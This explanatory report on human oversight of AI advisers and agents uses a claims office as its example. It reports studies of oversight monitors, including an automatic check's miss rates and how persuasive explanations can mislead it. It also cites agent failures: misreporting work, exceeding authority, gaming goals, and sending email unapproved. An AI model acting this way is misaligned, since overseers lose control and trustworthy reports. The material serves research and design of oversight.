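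There is better evidence for the narrower approach of teaching people about one specific weakness of an AI. *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which people supervised a changing process with an AI's support. Those who learned about a weakness beforehand outperformed those who had the same AI without this information, particularly when the AI erred, which means that they stepped in at the right moments. Knowing about the weakness did not lower their trust once they had used the system.

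The information concerned a recognisable situation, as did the line of text that helped people with woodpeckers in the experiment by Cabrera et al. A handler who reads "The AI often misses that a pipe was concealed" knows what to look for in the file, whereas one who reads "AI struggles with unusual cases" has to guess which cases are unusual.

Whatever the office teaches has to be correct. In *Don't be Fooled* (2024), a study of 160 people, some participants received correct AI advice with incorrect explanations. They picked up the faulty reasoning and did worse at the task even after the AI was gone. Checking only the AI's answers would not have caught this, so an experienced assessor should also check the reasons before an office uses AI-written explanations as teaching material.

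### When feedback can teach

Berger and colleagues note that feedback helps people learn if it is accurate and prompt and if the cases contain clues that predict the outcome. Live claims often do not meet these conditions. Jones and colleagues make the same point about advice in general. The results of a career move or a business decision may come late, depend on many other things, or never become clear.

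In insurance, the missing outcomes are also a biased sample. Suppose the AI rejects 100 claims and 20 of the rejections are wrong, but only 5 of those 20 claimants complain. A handler who learns of errors only through complaints will think 95% of the AI's rejections are right, when 80% are. She will hear even less about claims that the AI wrongly pays, because claimants have little reason to report them.

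Delegation hides a further fact. When she gives a claim to the AI, she doesn't find out whether she would have got it right, and when she keeps one, she may never see the AI's answer. To learn which of them is better at a kind of claim, she needs both answers to the same claims. Past claims can provide what live work lacks:

| What learning requires | Why live claims may not provide it | What a practice case provides |
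|---|---|---|
| A known outcome | Most mistakes never come to light | An answer agreed by senior assessors |
| A prompt outcome | Appeals take months | The answer seconds after her decision |
| A reliable outcome | An appeal may succeed because of new documents | A judgment on the same file she saw |
| A comparison | Only one party decides each claim | Her answer and the AI's, side by side |

### A procedure for practising on past claims

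Nobody has tested the following procedure as a whole. It combines the features that the experiments support with some precautions against their flaws.

1. **Draw the claims at random from closed files, within each type.** If the office takes only claims that went to appeal, handlers will practise on an unusual selection. It should also exclude claims that the vendor used to train the AI, because the AI will look better on those than on new ones. As in a trial, senior assessors then agree on the right answers without seeing the earlier decisions.

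2. **State the known accuracy figures first.** With 20 practice claims and a true accuracy of 70%, chance alone can easily produce results anywhere from 50% to 90%. Handlers should take the overall rates from the office's records and use the practice claims to learn which individual claims are exceptions.

3. **Have the handler choose before she decides.** She looks at the claim as briefly as she would in real work and says whether she would keep or delegate it. Then she works through it, gives her own answer and says how sure she is. Only after that does she see the AI's answer and the correct one. Each claim now tests her choice, her judgment and her confidence separately.

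4. **Keep the types apart and show a running count for both parties.** After ten slow leaks, the screen might show "You: 8 right. AI: 5 right." This counteracts the tendency to leave an estimate unchanged after each single result, and a fresh count for burst pipes discourages her from carrying over an impression of the AI that doesn't apply.

5. **Go through the claims that only one of them got right.** These are the claims on which her choice matters. An assessor can point out what they have in common, such as a concealed pipe, and the handler can write her own two-sentence rule for when to delegate. A trainer who reads the rule will quickly see whether she has drawn the wrong lesson.

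6. **Test her on new claims without feedback.** The test should include claims on which handlers do better than the AI as well as claims on which they do worse, so that delegating more cannot pass for delegating well. Ideally, the office trains a random half of its handlers first and compares them with the rest, then repeats the test a month or two later to see whether the effect lasts.

Some handlers will still choose no better than chance within a type of claim. If most do, the claims may contain no visible sign of whether the handler or the AI will get them right. More practice won't help with that, so the office should assign those claims by a fixed rule or by the AI's confidence.

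### What to do when the model changes

What users learn about an AI applies to the version they practised with. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) describes how, after an update, people tend to keep relying on their old understanding of the system, and joint performance drops substantially, then recovers as they relearn. The paper argues that recovery takes longer when users cannot see how the model's reasoning has changed.

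People's trust in an AI can lag behind its performance, whether the AI gets worse or better. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting an AI after an update had made it worse. Paderborn University's *AI study shows* describes a study in which the AI's performance declined and then recovered, but people's trust did not return to its original level.

An update can improve the AI without making it worse at anything and still not improve the team's results. Suppose a new version raises the AI's accuracy on water damage from 70% to 90% and leaves windscreens at 95%. Working alone, the AI would now get 940 of the month's 1,000 claims right instead of 900. But a handler who has learned to keep all water damage claims will go on doing so, and the office will still get 930 right, as before.

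The office can catch this before the new version goes live by running both versions on the stored practice claims and counting the changes. On 200 water damage claims, the new version might correct 48 of the old one's mistakes and make 8 new ones, which would account for the rise from 140 right to 180. Those 8 deserve a close look because experienced handlers have good reason to trust the AI on such claims. If several involve underfloor heating, the office should tell handlers that before anything else about the update.

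A notice of the update can then be very short, such as "From Monday, delegate water damage claims unless there is underfloor heating." *Assessing Policy Updates* also cites evidence that telling people about an update can help repair trust after failures. But trust is not the aim here, and telling handlers only that the AI has improved could encourage them to delegate the wrong claims. Handlers need no retraining if the comparison shows no change in which claims they should delegate. If it does show a change, a short session on the affected claim types should be enough, and the running counts for those types should restart from zero.

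This routine depends on the office knowing when the model changes. The office should ask the vendor for advance notice and a period when both the old and new versions are available. It should also rerun the practice claims at regular intervals, in case the vendor changes the model without notice. It has to add newly closed claims to the practice set, since handlers will come to remember the old ones. If updates arrive faster than people can relearn, the office should let software make more of the assignments, because recalculating a threshold on stored claims takes far less time than retraining every handler.

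## Supervising an AI agent that carries out a task

A claims handler who receives a recommendation has one thing to judge, whereas an agent that settles the whole claim may take 20 steps. Even if each step is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the agent will settle only about 82% of claims without a mistake. The handler has to set limits before the agent starts, notice when something goes wrong, and take over while she can still change the outcome.

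Showing a supervisor every action the agent takes is easy but doesn't help much. If an office handles 1,000 claims a month and the agent takes 20 steps per claim, the record would contain 20,000 actions. Reading each entry for five seconds would take the supervisor about 28 hours a month, which would use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

### Approving an action without reviewing it

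According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of its permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of actions if 97% were harmless. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the command in one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous one that could not run. Anthropic also put the same dangerous commands through an automatic check, in which a second AI system reviews the agent's actions and blocks risky ones. The overlap shown in the table is calculated from the published totals.

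| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed. Together, the check and the testers would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, hardly more than the check alone. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve, would produce such a drop. But the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

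Anthropic was justifying its decision to replace prompts with the automatic check as the default for most of its subscribers. The testers were not protecting their own code, and people who were might check more carefully. The article also reports that, among real sessions flagged by the company's safety systems, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. However, users had chosen their own mode, so those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work.

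An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is more cautious. In 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped, the check missed 17%, with a margin of error of about 10 points. In those misses, it usually identified the danger but mistook something the user had written for consent. Both articles still advise people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

The check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. Anthropic removed the explanations because a persuasive one could lead the check to a bad decision, much as fluent explanations swayed the medical students. When the engineers restored the explanations and results, the check did worse on cases of overstepping.

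Suppose that 20 of the claims agent's 20,000 monthly actions are seriously harmful. A handler as attentive as the testers would answer 20,000 prompts and stop about 3 of the harmful actions. Anthropic measured a check on its own employees' work that blocked 89% of harmful actions and 0.4% of harmless ones. At those rates, a check would stop about 18 of the agent's harmful actions and also block about 80 harmless ones. If the handler sees only the blocked actions, nearly one in five is harmful, compared with one in 1,000 of all actions, so she has far more reason to read each one. These rates come from coding and from different tests, so the office would have to measure its own.

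### Finding errors in finished work

People also miss errors when they have time to inspect the result. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic tests that participants could run. The instructions warned that these tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of these 71 tasks. In 79% of the rest, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

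In other tasks, the tests failed visibly, which made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. When the task right after a visible failure had a hidden defect, participants fixed it 12 times out of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it 1 time out of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, a claims office shouldn't expect one visible mistake to keep its handlers alert for the rest of the week.

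An office can't measure attention by counting clicks. Participants who fixed the hidden defect spent more of their time not typing, presumably reading or thinking. They also took longer, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 for those who missed it.

A better record might help people find errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied this in three experiments with 12 people each, using an agent that browses the web. In the first, participants could watch the agent, read its full record and intervene, but 16 of the 31 completed tasks still ended with a wrong result. One task was to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets at an aquarium. For six participants, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of them noticed.

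In the second experiment, people judged an agent's finished work. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But people who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the steps looked reasonable, and a reasonable sequence of steps can still contain an error such as a misread price.

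The third experiment added the list, with links to the evidence, to the full record:

| | Full record | Full record with linked list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments, of 48 | 35 | 37 |
| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display made people faster but hardly more accurate, and it made them more confident when they were wrong. One likely cause is that the list put a green tick, which looks like the result of an inspection, beside each requirement the agent had recorded as met, even if the record was wrong.

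Other tests of improved displays have gone better. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about long agent runs. With the new display, they got 93% right and took 90 seconds per question, compared with 80% and 145 seconds with the agent's standard display. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) also reports faster and more accurate answers when a structured view replaced a coding agent's own log. In both studies, people knew from the questions what to look for, whereas a claims handler has to suspect, without being asked, that the agent misread an invoice.

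*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a hidden process against a visible one. Twenty regular users of agents reviewed finished tasks that contained errors, with or without an editable diagram of what the agent had done. The diagram improved their understanding and helped them find errors, including some they could not have identified from the final output. They succeeded mainly when they compared several sources of evidence, so a diagram on the claims screen should link each step to the invoice, policy clause or payment it concerns.

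### Reviewing the plan before work starts

A plan is much shorter than a record, and the handler can change it before the agent has done anything. The best controlled test of this is He, Demartini and Gadiraju's *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), in which 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation. The researchers randomly decided whether each person could edit the agent's plan, and whether she could approve or correct each action. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models. The table shows how often the task ended correctly, on average and for three of the tasks:

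| Task | No involvement | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all six | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Exchange currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Set alarms (sound plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book a trip (sound plan, poor execution) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

The averages did not differ significantly. Editing the plan helped when the plan was flawed, and checking the actions helped when the agent carried out a sound plan badly. But people who could edit a sound plan sometimes made it worse. Taking part in both stages also increased people's workload.

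Participants were poor at recognising bad plans. On the three tasks where the original plan was flawed, no more than 27% of people in any group judged correctly whether to trust it. The 39% rejection rate in Anthropic's data therefore suggests that users read plans, but not that they reject the right ones. Many users may have rejected a workable plan because they wanted something else.

A handler may know that a customer is elderly and has no heating, or that the office promised to replace the whole floor, which is a good reason to ask her. The plan screen should show her the choices that depend on such facts, for example "Repair or replace?", instead of a 20-step plan to rewrite.

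### Failures that users report

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities to find out how agents disappoint the people who delegate to them. They left out cases where the agent lacked the ability to do the task. With the help of a language model, they found 6,623 descriptions of failures and sorted them into 23 types and seven groups. The examples here apply the groups to insurance claims.

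| Group | Share of failures | Example in a claims office |
|---|---|---|
| Wasting resources or stopping at the wrong time | 29.0% | The agent keeps searching for an invoice it already has |
| Departing from instructions or plans | 26.8% | It orders an inspection that the handler ruled out |
| Misreporting | 17.3% | It reports checking an exclusion but never opened the policy |
| Misjudging its authority | 15.7% | It makes a large payment without asking |
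| Poor social conduct | 6.8% | It sounds certain about a doubtful claim |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | It sends one customer's file to another |
| Gaming the goal | 1.9% | It closes disputed claims to shorten its average settlement time |

These shares reflect what people complain about, not how often agents fail. When Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users which failures they had encountered, the answers had almost no correlation with the ranking on Reddit.

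Each of these users read short scenarios about five types of failure and rated them. They thought the more severe types were also harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61), and they rated bypassing a security control and exposing information as the most severe. Only 14 to 17 people rated each type, and they were judging scenarios rather than trying to detect real failures. People also can't report failures they never noticed. Even so, the result is a reason not to rely on a handler's vigilance, since handlers may be least likely to notice the failures that users consider most severe.

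Users rated unnecessary requests for permission among the least serious failures, at 1.93 out of 5, but they may underestimate the harm. One such request takes a few seconds to answer, but after hundreds of them, a user may start approving requests without checking them, including important ones.

Mittal and colleagues make recommendations for each stage of a task, though they have not tested them. Before the agent starts, the interface should show how it has interpreted the task, perhaps with a dry run that the user can correct. While the agent works, the interface should group its actions by goal and alert the user when it departs from the request. Afterwards, the interface should provide evidence from the system itself, such as screenshots or a short replay, because the agent's own report may be false.

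The sample limits how far the findings apply. Most posts came from communities about coding or running language models, and people tend to post about unusual or infuriating experiences. The 73 users delegated to agents often, and nearly half worked in software engineering. A claims handler who has never used an agent may notice fewer failures. She may also forget the ones she notices, since only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure before they saw the scenarios. A button for flagging odd behaviour as it happens would give the office a better list of failures than an annual survey.

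### When the result is acceptable but the agent went too far

An agent can do a task well and still do something its user did not want. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) calls the resulting dissatisfaction "delegation regret." In the study, 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, for five tasks and rated each one from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
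|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first. All 20 students objected, although most considered the text adequate or good. One admitted telling the agent to send the email but still expected a chance to review it. Likewise, a handler who tells her office's agent to "settle this claim" may not be approving whatever letter it writes.

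The researchers designed the assignment check as the task with the highest stakes, but the students rated it as no more in need of approval than the low-stakes tasks. In the assignment check, the agent only gave advice, and the student kept the final decision. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people withdraw trust more when an action is irreversible and visible to others than when the stakes are high. The experiment can't separate these causes, because the email differed from the other tasks in several ways and every student did the tasks in the same order. The email also had the lowest rating for success, so some of the lost trust may reflect the quality of the work.

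Small side effects also bothered people. Eight students were surprised that the agent had saved the schedule as a new file without telling them. The researchers suggest showing previews before irreversible or externally visible actions, requiring separate permissions for each kind of action, displaying side effects, and making advice look clearly different from action.

People who want such safeguards may not behave cautiously without them. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) gave 73 students 16 tasks in a website content management system. One group used ordinary menus and forms, a second could also ask an AI assistant to do the work, and a third was told to use the assistant as much as possible. The third group averaged 5.7 clicks per task and the first group 10.0, but all three groups took about the same time.

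Students sent the assistant about as many messages when a task involved deleting something as when it involved reading or creating something. About half the variation in how much they used it came from differences between people. Dizon and colleagues therefore recommend building previews, confirmations and undo into the way the agent carries out actions, rather than relying on users to hold back on risky ones. This is sensible, although the students had no reason to fear deleting records in a test system, and a count of messages doesn't show how carefully someone wrote them. They also advise against making delegation the default, but their data support this less well because they did not compare how many mistakes each group made.

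### Choosing controls for an agent

The claims office can start by limiting what the agent can do, because limits work even when nobody is watching. For example, a payment limit in the banking software prevents a £50,000 error whether or not the handler reads the record. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that use a computer. The choice of method had a larger effect on how many problematic actions users encountered than on their ability to correct them.

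Limits should depend on the action, since the same agent may be safe to leave alone with a file search and unsafe with a payment:

| What the agent wants to do | Control |
|---|---|
| Read this customer's claim and policy | Allow it and record it |
| Edit a draft or a note | Allow it and keep the old version |
| Ask the garage for an invoice | Allow it within a fixed template |
| Pay up to £500 | Hold the payment for two hours so that the handler can cancel it |
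| Pay more, or reject a claim | Ask the handler, showing the amount, recipient and letter |
| Send a file to an unknown address | Block it |

To decide whether a prompt is worth showing, the office can estimate

*benefit of a prompt = chance the action is wrong × chance the handler notices × loss she prevents − cost of interrupting her*

Suppose one large payment in 200 is wrong, the average loss is £1,500, and she notices 40% of the errors. The prompt then saves £3 on average, which easily justifies a minute of her time if a minute costs 50p. If one invoice request in 200 is wrong and each error costs £5, the prompt saves only a penny on average, and it does harm if it makes her less attentive to the next payment. Asking her only at the end is also risky because, as Wu and colleagues note, errors can accumulate until recovery is expensive. One extra check before the agent commits to an expensive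 repair may be enough.

People may also turn off permission prompts that appear too often. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions with its coding agent start in a mode that skips them. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, one participant described an agent that stopped asking after a while but kept working. The claims screen should always show what the agent may currently do without asking, and a permission the handler grants for one claim should expire with that claim.

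Many approval prompts are unnecessary when users can undo the agent's actions. Anthropic's check lets the agent edit files inside a project without review because programmers can inspect and reverse those edits later. Emails and payments can't be reversed this way, so the system has to delay them long enough for the user to cancel. When the user stops the agent, the interface also needs to list what the agent has finished, what is still pending and what can't be reversed. Without that list, a handler who takes over at step 12 may pay the garage a second time.

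Undo is useless for errors that nobody finds, which is why the office also needs reports of exceptions. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) recommends flagging steps that are uncertain or have a large impact. For one claim, such a report might read:

- Estimated: the age of the boiler, because the invoice doesn't give it
- Not found: the plumber's second report
- Changed from the plan: paid the garage directly instead of the customer
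- Side effects: created one file and sent two emails

Software should fill in the last two lines from the payment and email systems, so that they don't depend on the agent's account. The first two are harder to verify, because an agent won't list a guess it doesn't recognise as one. The handler should therefore also check a random sample of claims with no reported exceptions, working from the original documents before she reads the agent's report.

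The office can test this the way Anthropic tested its prompts. It can set up a copy of the system where no payment can go through and insert a few harmful actions among ordinary ones, some early in a session and some after an hour. It should count how many harmful actions the handlers stop, how many harmless ones they block and how long they take, then compare the results with those of the automatic limits alone. If the handlers stop almost nothing that the limits miss, more prompts won't help, and the handlers' time is better spent on the random sample.

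## Published guidelines and legal duties for delegation interfaces

Even an office that tests every item before displaying it must consider published guidelines that recommend showing more information, and comply with laws that require some of it regardless of the test results.

The oldest of four influential sets of guidelines is *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research. It gives 12 principles for software in which either the user or the system can start the next step. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019), by Amershi and colleagues, most of them also at Microsoft, gives 18 guidelines for AI products of all kinds. The two newer sets are about agents. Design Principles FTW's *Agent Interaction Guidelines* (2025) lists six guidelines, and *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams* (2026), by Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues,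 proposes 24 for people who work with agents built on language models.

| Set | Main concern | Basis | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared initiative, 1999 | When software should act, ask or wait | Work on a scheduling assistant | No trial of the whole set |
| AI products, 2019 | What users should see and control | More than 150 earlier recommendations | 49 practitioners looked for examples in 20 products |
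| Agent interaction, 2025 | How an agent identifies itself, reports its status and stops | None given | None given |
| Human-agent teams, 2026 | What agents, users, designers and employers should each do | 15 experts and 93 papers | 10 further experts reviewed the draft |

### When software should act, ask or wait

Horvitz treats every interruption as a drawback, so his principles help designers decide whether an interface should show something at all. He illustrated them with LookOut, a prototype that read a user's emails and could open the calendar and fill in an appointment. LookOut estimated how likely the user was to want this help, then compared the expected value of acting, asking and doing nothing.

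An office can apply the same method to an agent that finds a claim without an invoice and could write to the garage for it. These invented values are in minutes of the handler's time:

| | She wants the letter sent | She does not |
|---|---|---|
| Send it | Saves 5 | Costs 20 |
| Ask her first | Saves 4 | Costs 1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

If *p* is the probability that she wants the letter sent, then:

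*asking beats doing nothing if 4p > 1 − p, which means if p is above 20%*

*sending beats asking if 5p − 20(1 − p) > 4p − (1 − p), which means if p is above 95%*

Between 20% and 95%, the agent should ask.

This assumes that she answers every question correctly. Suppose instead that she mistakenly approves 60% of unwanted letters. Asking about an unwanted letter then takes 1 minute when she rejects it and 21 when she approves it, or 13 on average instead of 1. Asking is now the best choice only when the chance that the letter is wanted is between about 76% and 88%. Below that range, the agent should leave the letter unsent. Above it, the agent should send the letter without asking, because her review prevents too few mistakes to justify the interruption. An office should therefore measure how well its handlers answer questions before it relies on asking them.

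### What expert approval shows

Amershi and colleagues condensed their 18 guidelines from recommendations made in research and industry. Forty-nine practitioners then looked for examples of popular products following or breaking each one. The exercise showed that designers could understand the guidelines and recognise them in very different products, but it did not measure whether people made better decisions with products that followed the guidelines.

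Yurrita and colleagues first held a workshop where 15 experts on human-AI teams turned older guidelines into requirements for an agent that carries out tasks on websites. The experts wanted agents to be transparent, within limits. One said, "You don't want to [get] an explanation for every click." The researchers then searched for studies of people working with language models, kept 93 of the 241 papers they found, and extracted 481 recommendations, many overlapping.

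Where a paper made no recommendation, the researchers derived one from its results. For example, interviews and similar evidence in one paper suggested that AI characters should have emotional intelligence, so the researchers recommended building it in. Reviewers later doubted that agents should have it, and the researchers added "when appropriate" to the guideline on emotional needs. A wish that appears in enough papers can therefore become a guideline, although nobody has tested what happens when designers fulfill it.

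The ten reviewers each read about a failure involving a health, coding, legal or travel assistant, then went through the draft and suggested actions that might have prevented it. Five did this in writing and five aloud. The researchers discarded one written response because its quality dropped partway through, leaving nine sets of ratings. The reviewers considered the guidelines relevant to coding and legal work but had doubts about their relevance to the travel assistant, and one asked who the team was supposed to be in that case. All 25 experts, including those in the workshop, worked at academic institutions.

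A review like this is a good way to find unclear wording, and it can also reveal risks. The researchers merged several guidelines that seemed to overlap. After reviewers warned that step-by-step explanations could lead people to over-rely on an agent, the researchers changed "explanations" to "information" in the guideline on verifying output. But reviewers can only predict whether an action would prevent a failure. In the experiments by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a list of requirements with links to the evidence made people more confident when they accepted wrong answers, even though it had looked like an obvious improvement.

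Researchers could test whether a set of guidelines improves results by giving it to some design teams and not others, then having people work with each team's screen. The precision of such a study would depend more on the number of screens than on the number of decisions people made. If people's accuracy varied from screen to screen with a standard deviation of four percentage points, a study with ten design teams in each group could reliably detect only differences of about five points or more. Testing one recommendation at a time on a single screen is much cheaper and also shows which recommendation made the difference.

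### Where experiments support the guidelines

Amershi and colleagues recommend that designers "Make clear how well the system can do what it can do." Yurrita and colleagues have a similar guideline, "Inform your teammate about your capabilities and limitations." Experiments support this advice when people are told about a weakness they can recognise in individual cases, or are given the AI's accuracy for each type of case alongside facts about the task. A single overall accuracy figure makes people follow the AI more but hardly improves their decisions. None of the four sets has a headline guideline that recommends showing people how often they themselves are right, although people's poor judgement of their own ability was a main obstacle in the delegation experiments.

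Microsoft also tells designers to "Display information relevant to the user's current task and environment." This fits the evidence better than a general call for transparency, provided that "relevant" means relevant to the decision whether to delegate. The age of a boiler is relevant to a water damage claim, but it belongs beside the delegate button only if it affects who should decide the claim.

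**Explanations.** The 2019 guideline "Make clear why the system did what it did" is the hardest to reconcile with the experiments. In several of them, explanations made people more likely to accept recommendations, whether right or wrong. A designer can still follow the guideline by giving reasons on request and choosing reasons that the handler can check against a document. The 2026 set improves the wording by replacing "explanations" with "information", but a list of sources can also persuade people without informing them.

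The 2026 guidelines also recommend that agents "Provide data sources, uncertainty indicators and feedback channels." An uncertainty indicator is worth showing only if it helps settle disagreements between the handler and the AI, and even a well-calibrated one may not. For feedback, a database of failures would be useful, but one reviewer pointed out that people tend to write poor documentation. A one-click button for flagging odd behaviour takes less effort.

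**Actions and internal state.** According to Design Principles FTW, people should be able to see at a glance whether an agent is thinking, waiting, working or finished, and to inspect its reasoning and tool use when they need to. Checking the status takes little attention. The full record is useful for an investigation, but the experiments on agents give little reason to expect that people will find errors by routinely reading it.

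**Disclosure.** Both sets of guidelines for agents recommend telling people that they are dealing with an agent. Disclosure can make people less cooperative, but the law now requires it for many systems.

**Control and responsibility.** Microsoft recommends making it easy for users to edit the AI's work and recover from its mistakes. This is among the better supported recommendations, because people can still undo an error they missed in advance, as long as somebody finds it later. Design Principles FTW adds that "the final responsibility should always remain with a human." A manager can take responsibility for a delegation rule, so this doesn't require a handler to approve every action, though an office could misread it that way.

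### Who has to comply with the EU AI Act, and when

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended it, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the current dates. These are the ones that matter most for interfaces:

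| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Tell people that they are interacting with an AI (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 (Article 50) | 2 December 2026 |
| Information and human oversight for listed high-risk uses (Articles 13 and 14) | 2 December 2027 |
| The same, for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

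Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on a further extension, because the new dates do not depend on the standards. Only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, was available as of October 2026, according to a briefing in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Designers therefore don't yet have an agreed technical specification for effective oversight.

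Under the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a high-risk system already in service before the rules apply is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A vendor that keeps updating its model could therefore lose the exemption.

The claims office probably doesn't operate a high-risk system. In insurance, the Act lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies as high-risk. The law firm William Fry, commenting on the European Commission's draft guidelines, concludes that AI used solely for claims management falls outside this category.

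A public benefits office with an almost identical screen would have more duties. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify an AI that flags suspicious applications for sickness benefit as high-risk, even when a human case handler takes over every flagged application. They make an exception for an AI that only recommends which person or body should assess an application. A threshold rule based on the AI's confidence in its own assessment probably wouldn't qualify for this exception, because the AI must assess each application before the rule can assign it.

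The draft also exempts an AI that only summarises medical reports for a benefits decision, provided the case handler reviews the relevant information in the reports herself. Handlers may skip this review even if a staff manual requires it, so an office that relies on the exemption should log how often they open the reports and occasionally plant an error in a test summary to see whether they find it.

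Insurance law still applies to AI systems that are not high-risk. The *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025), from the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, sets out what national supervisors should expect of insurers under existing law. Insurers should take measures proportionate to a system's likely effect on customers and on the insurer. They remain responsible for systems they buy from others, and customers need a way to complain and seek redress.

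EIOPA accepts that insurers can't fully explain some systems, such as those that process images or text, and allows human oversight to compensate. This is reasonable if the overseer can detect errors without an explanation. A handler with the original photographs and enough time may be able to, but one who approves hundreds of actions an hour probably can't, so her oversight would compensate for very little.

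Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and rest solely on automated processing. This may apply when an AI rejects claims on its own, so an office should take legal advice before allowing it.

### What the Act requires and what it leaves open

The European Commission's *Article 13* sets out what the provider of a high-risk system must tell the deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it. The instructions for use must cover the system's accuracy, known circumstances that affect that accuracy and, when appropriate, the system's performance for specific groups of people. Where applicable, they must also include the information the deployer needs to interpret the output.

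These facts are a good basis for a delegation screen, and an insurer should ask its vendor for them even where the Act does not apply. But Article 13 doesn't specify which of them an individual handler should see, or when. It also doesn't require the most useful comparison, between how often the AI is right and how often the office's own staff are right on the same type of claim. The vendor couldn't supply that comparison anyway, because it depends on the staff.

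**Human oversight.** Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, a high-risk system must enable its human overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it for problems
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state

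Deployers, for their part, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

People can have all of these powers and still not use them well. Anthropic's testers could refuse every dangerous command but rarely did. Judging by Cau and Spano's results on overconfidence, being aware of over-reliance may not help much either. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", but it sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch. An office can set its own minimum, such as four in five planted errors, and treat a lower result as a design fault.

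Article 14 prescribes a procedure only for remote biometric identification. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. For other uses, the designer decides who assigns each case, what the overseer sees first and whether she reviews single actions, whole plans or a sample of results.

**Disclosure.** Article 50 applies whether or not a system is high-risk. The text in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* requires providers to ensure that people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. An insurer that commissions an agent and runs it under its own name may count as the provider. The duty also covers providers outside the EU when people in the EU use their system's output.

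The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the duty covers direct, two-way exchanges between an AI and a person. For the claims office, that has some uneven results:

| Situation | Notice required by Article 50? |
|---|---|
| The agent negotiates a repair bill with a garage owner | Yes |
| The agent exchanges data with the garage's booking software | No |
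| The AI assesses a claim in the background and the handler writes to the claimant | No |

The claimant in the last row may care more about the AI's role than the garage owner does, but Article 50 gives her no right to be told about it. If the office believes it owes her this information, telling her is voluntary.

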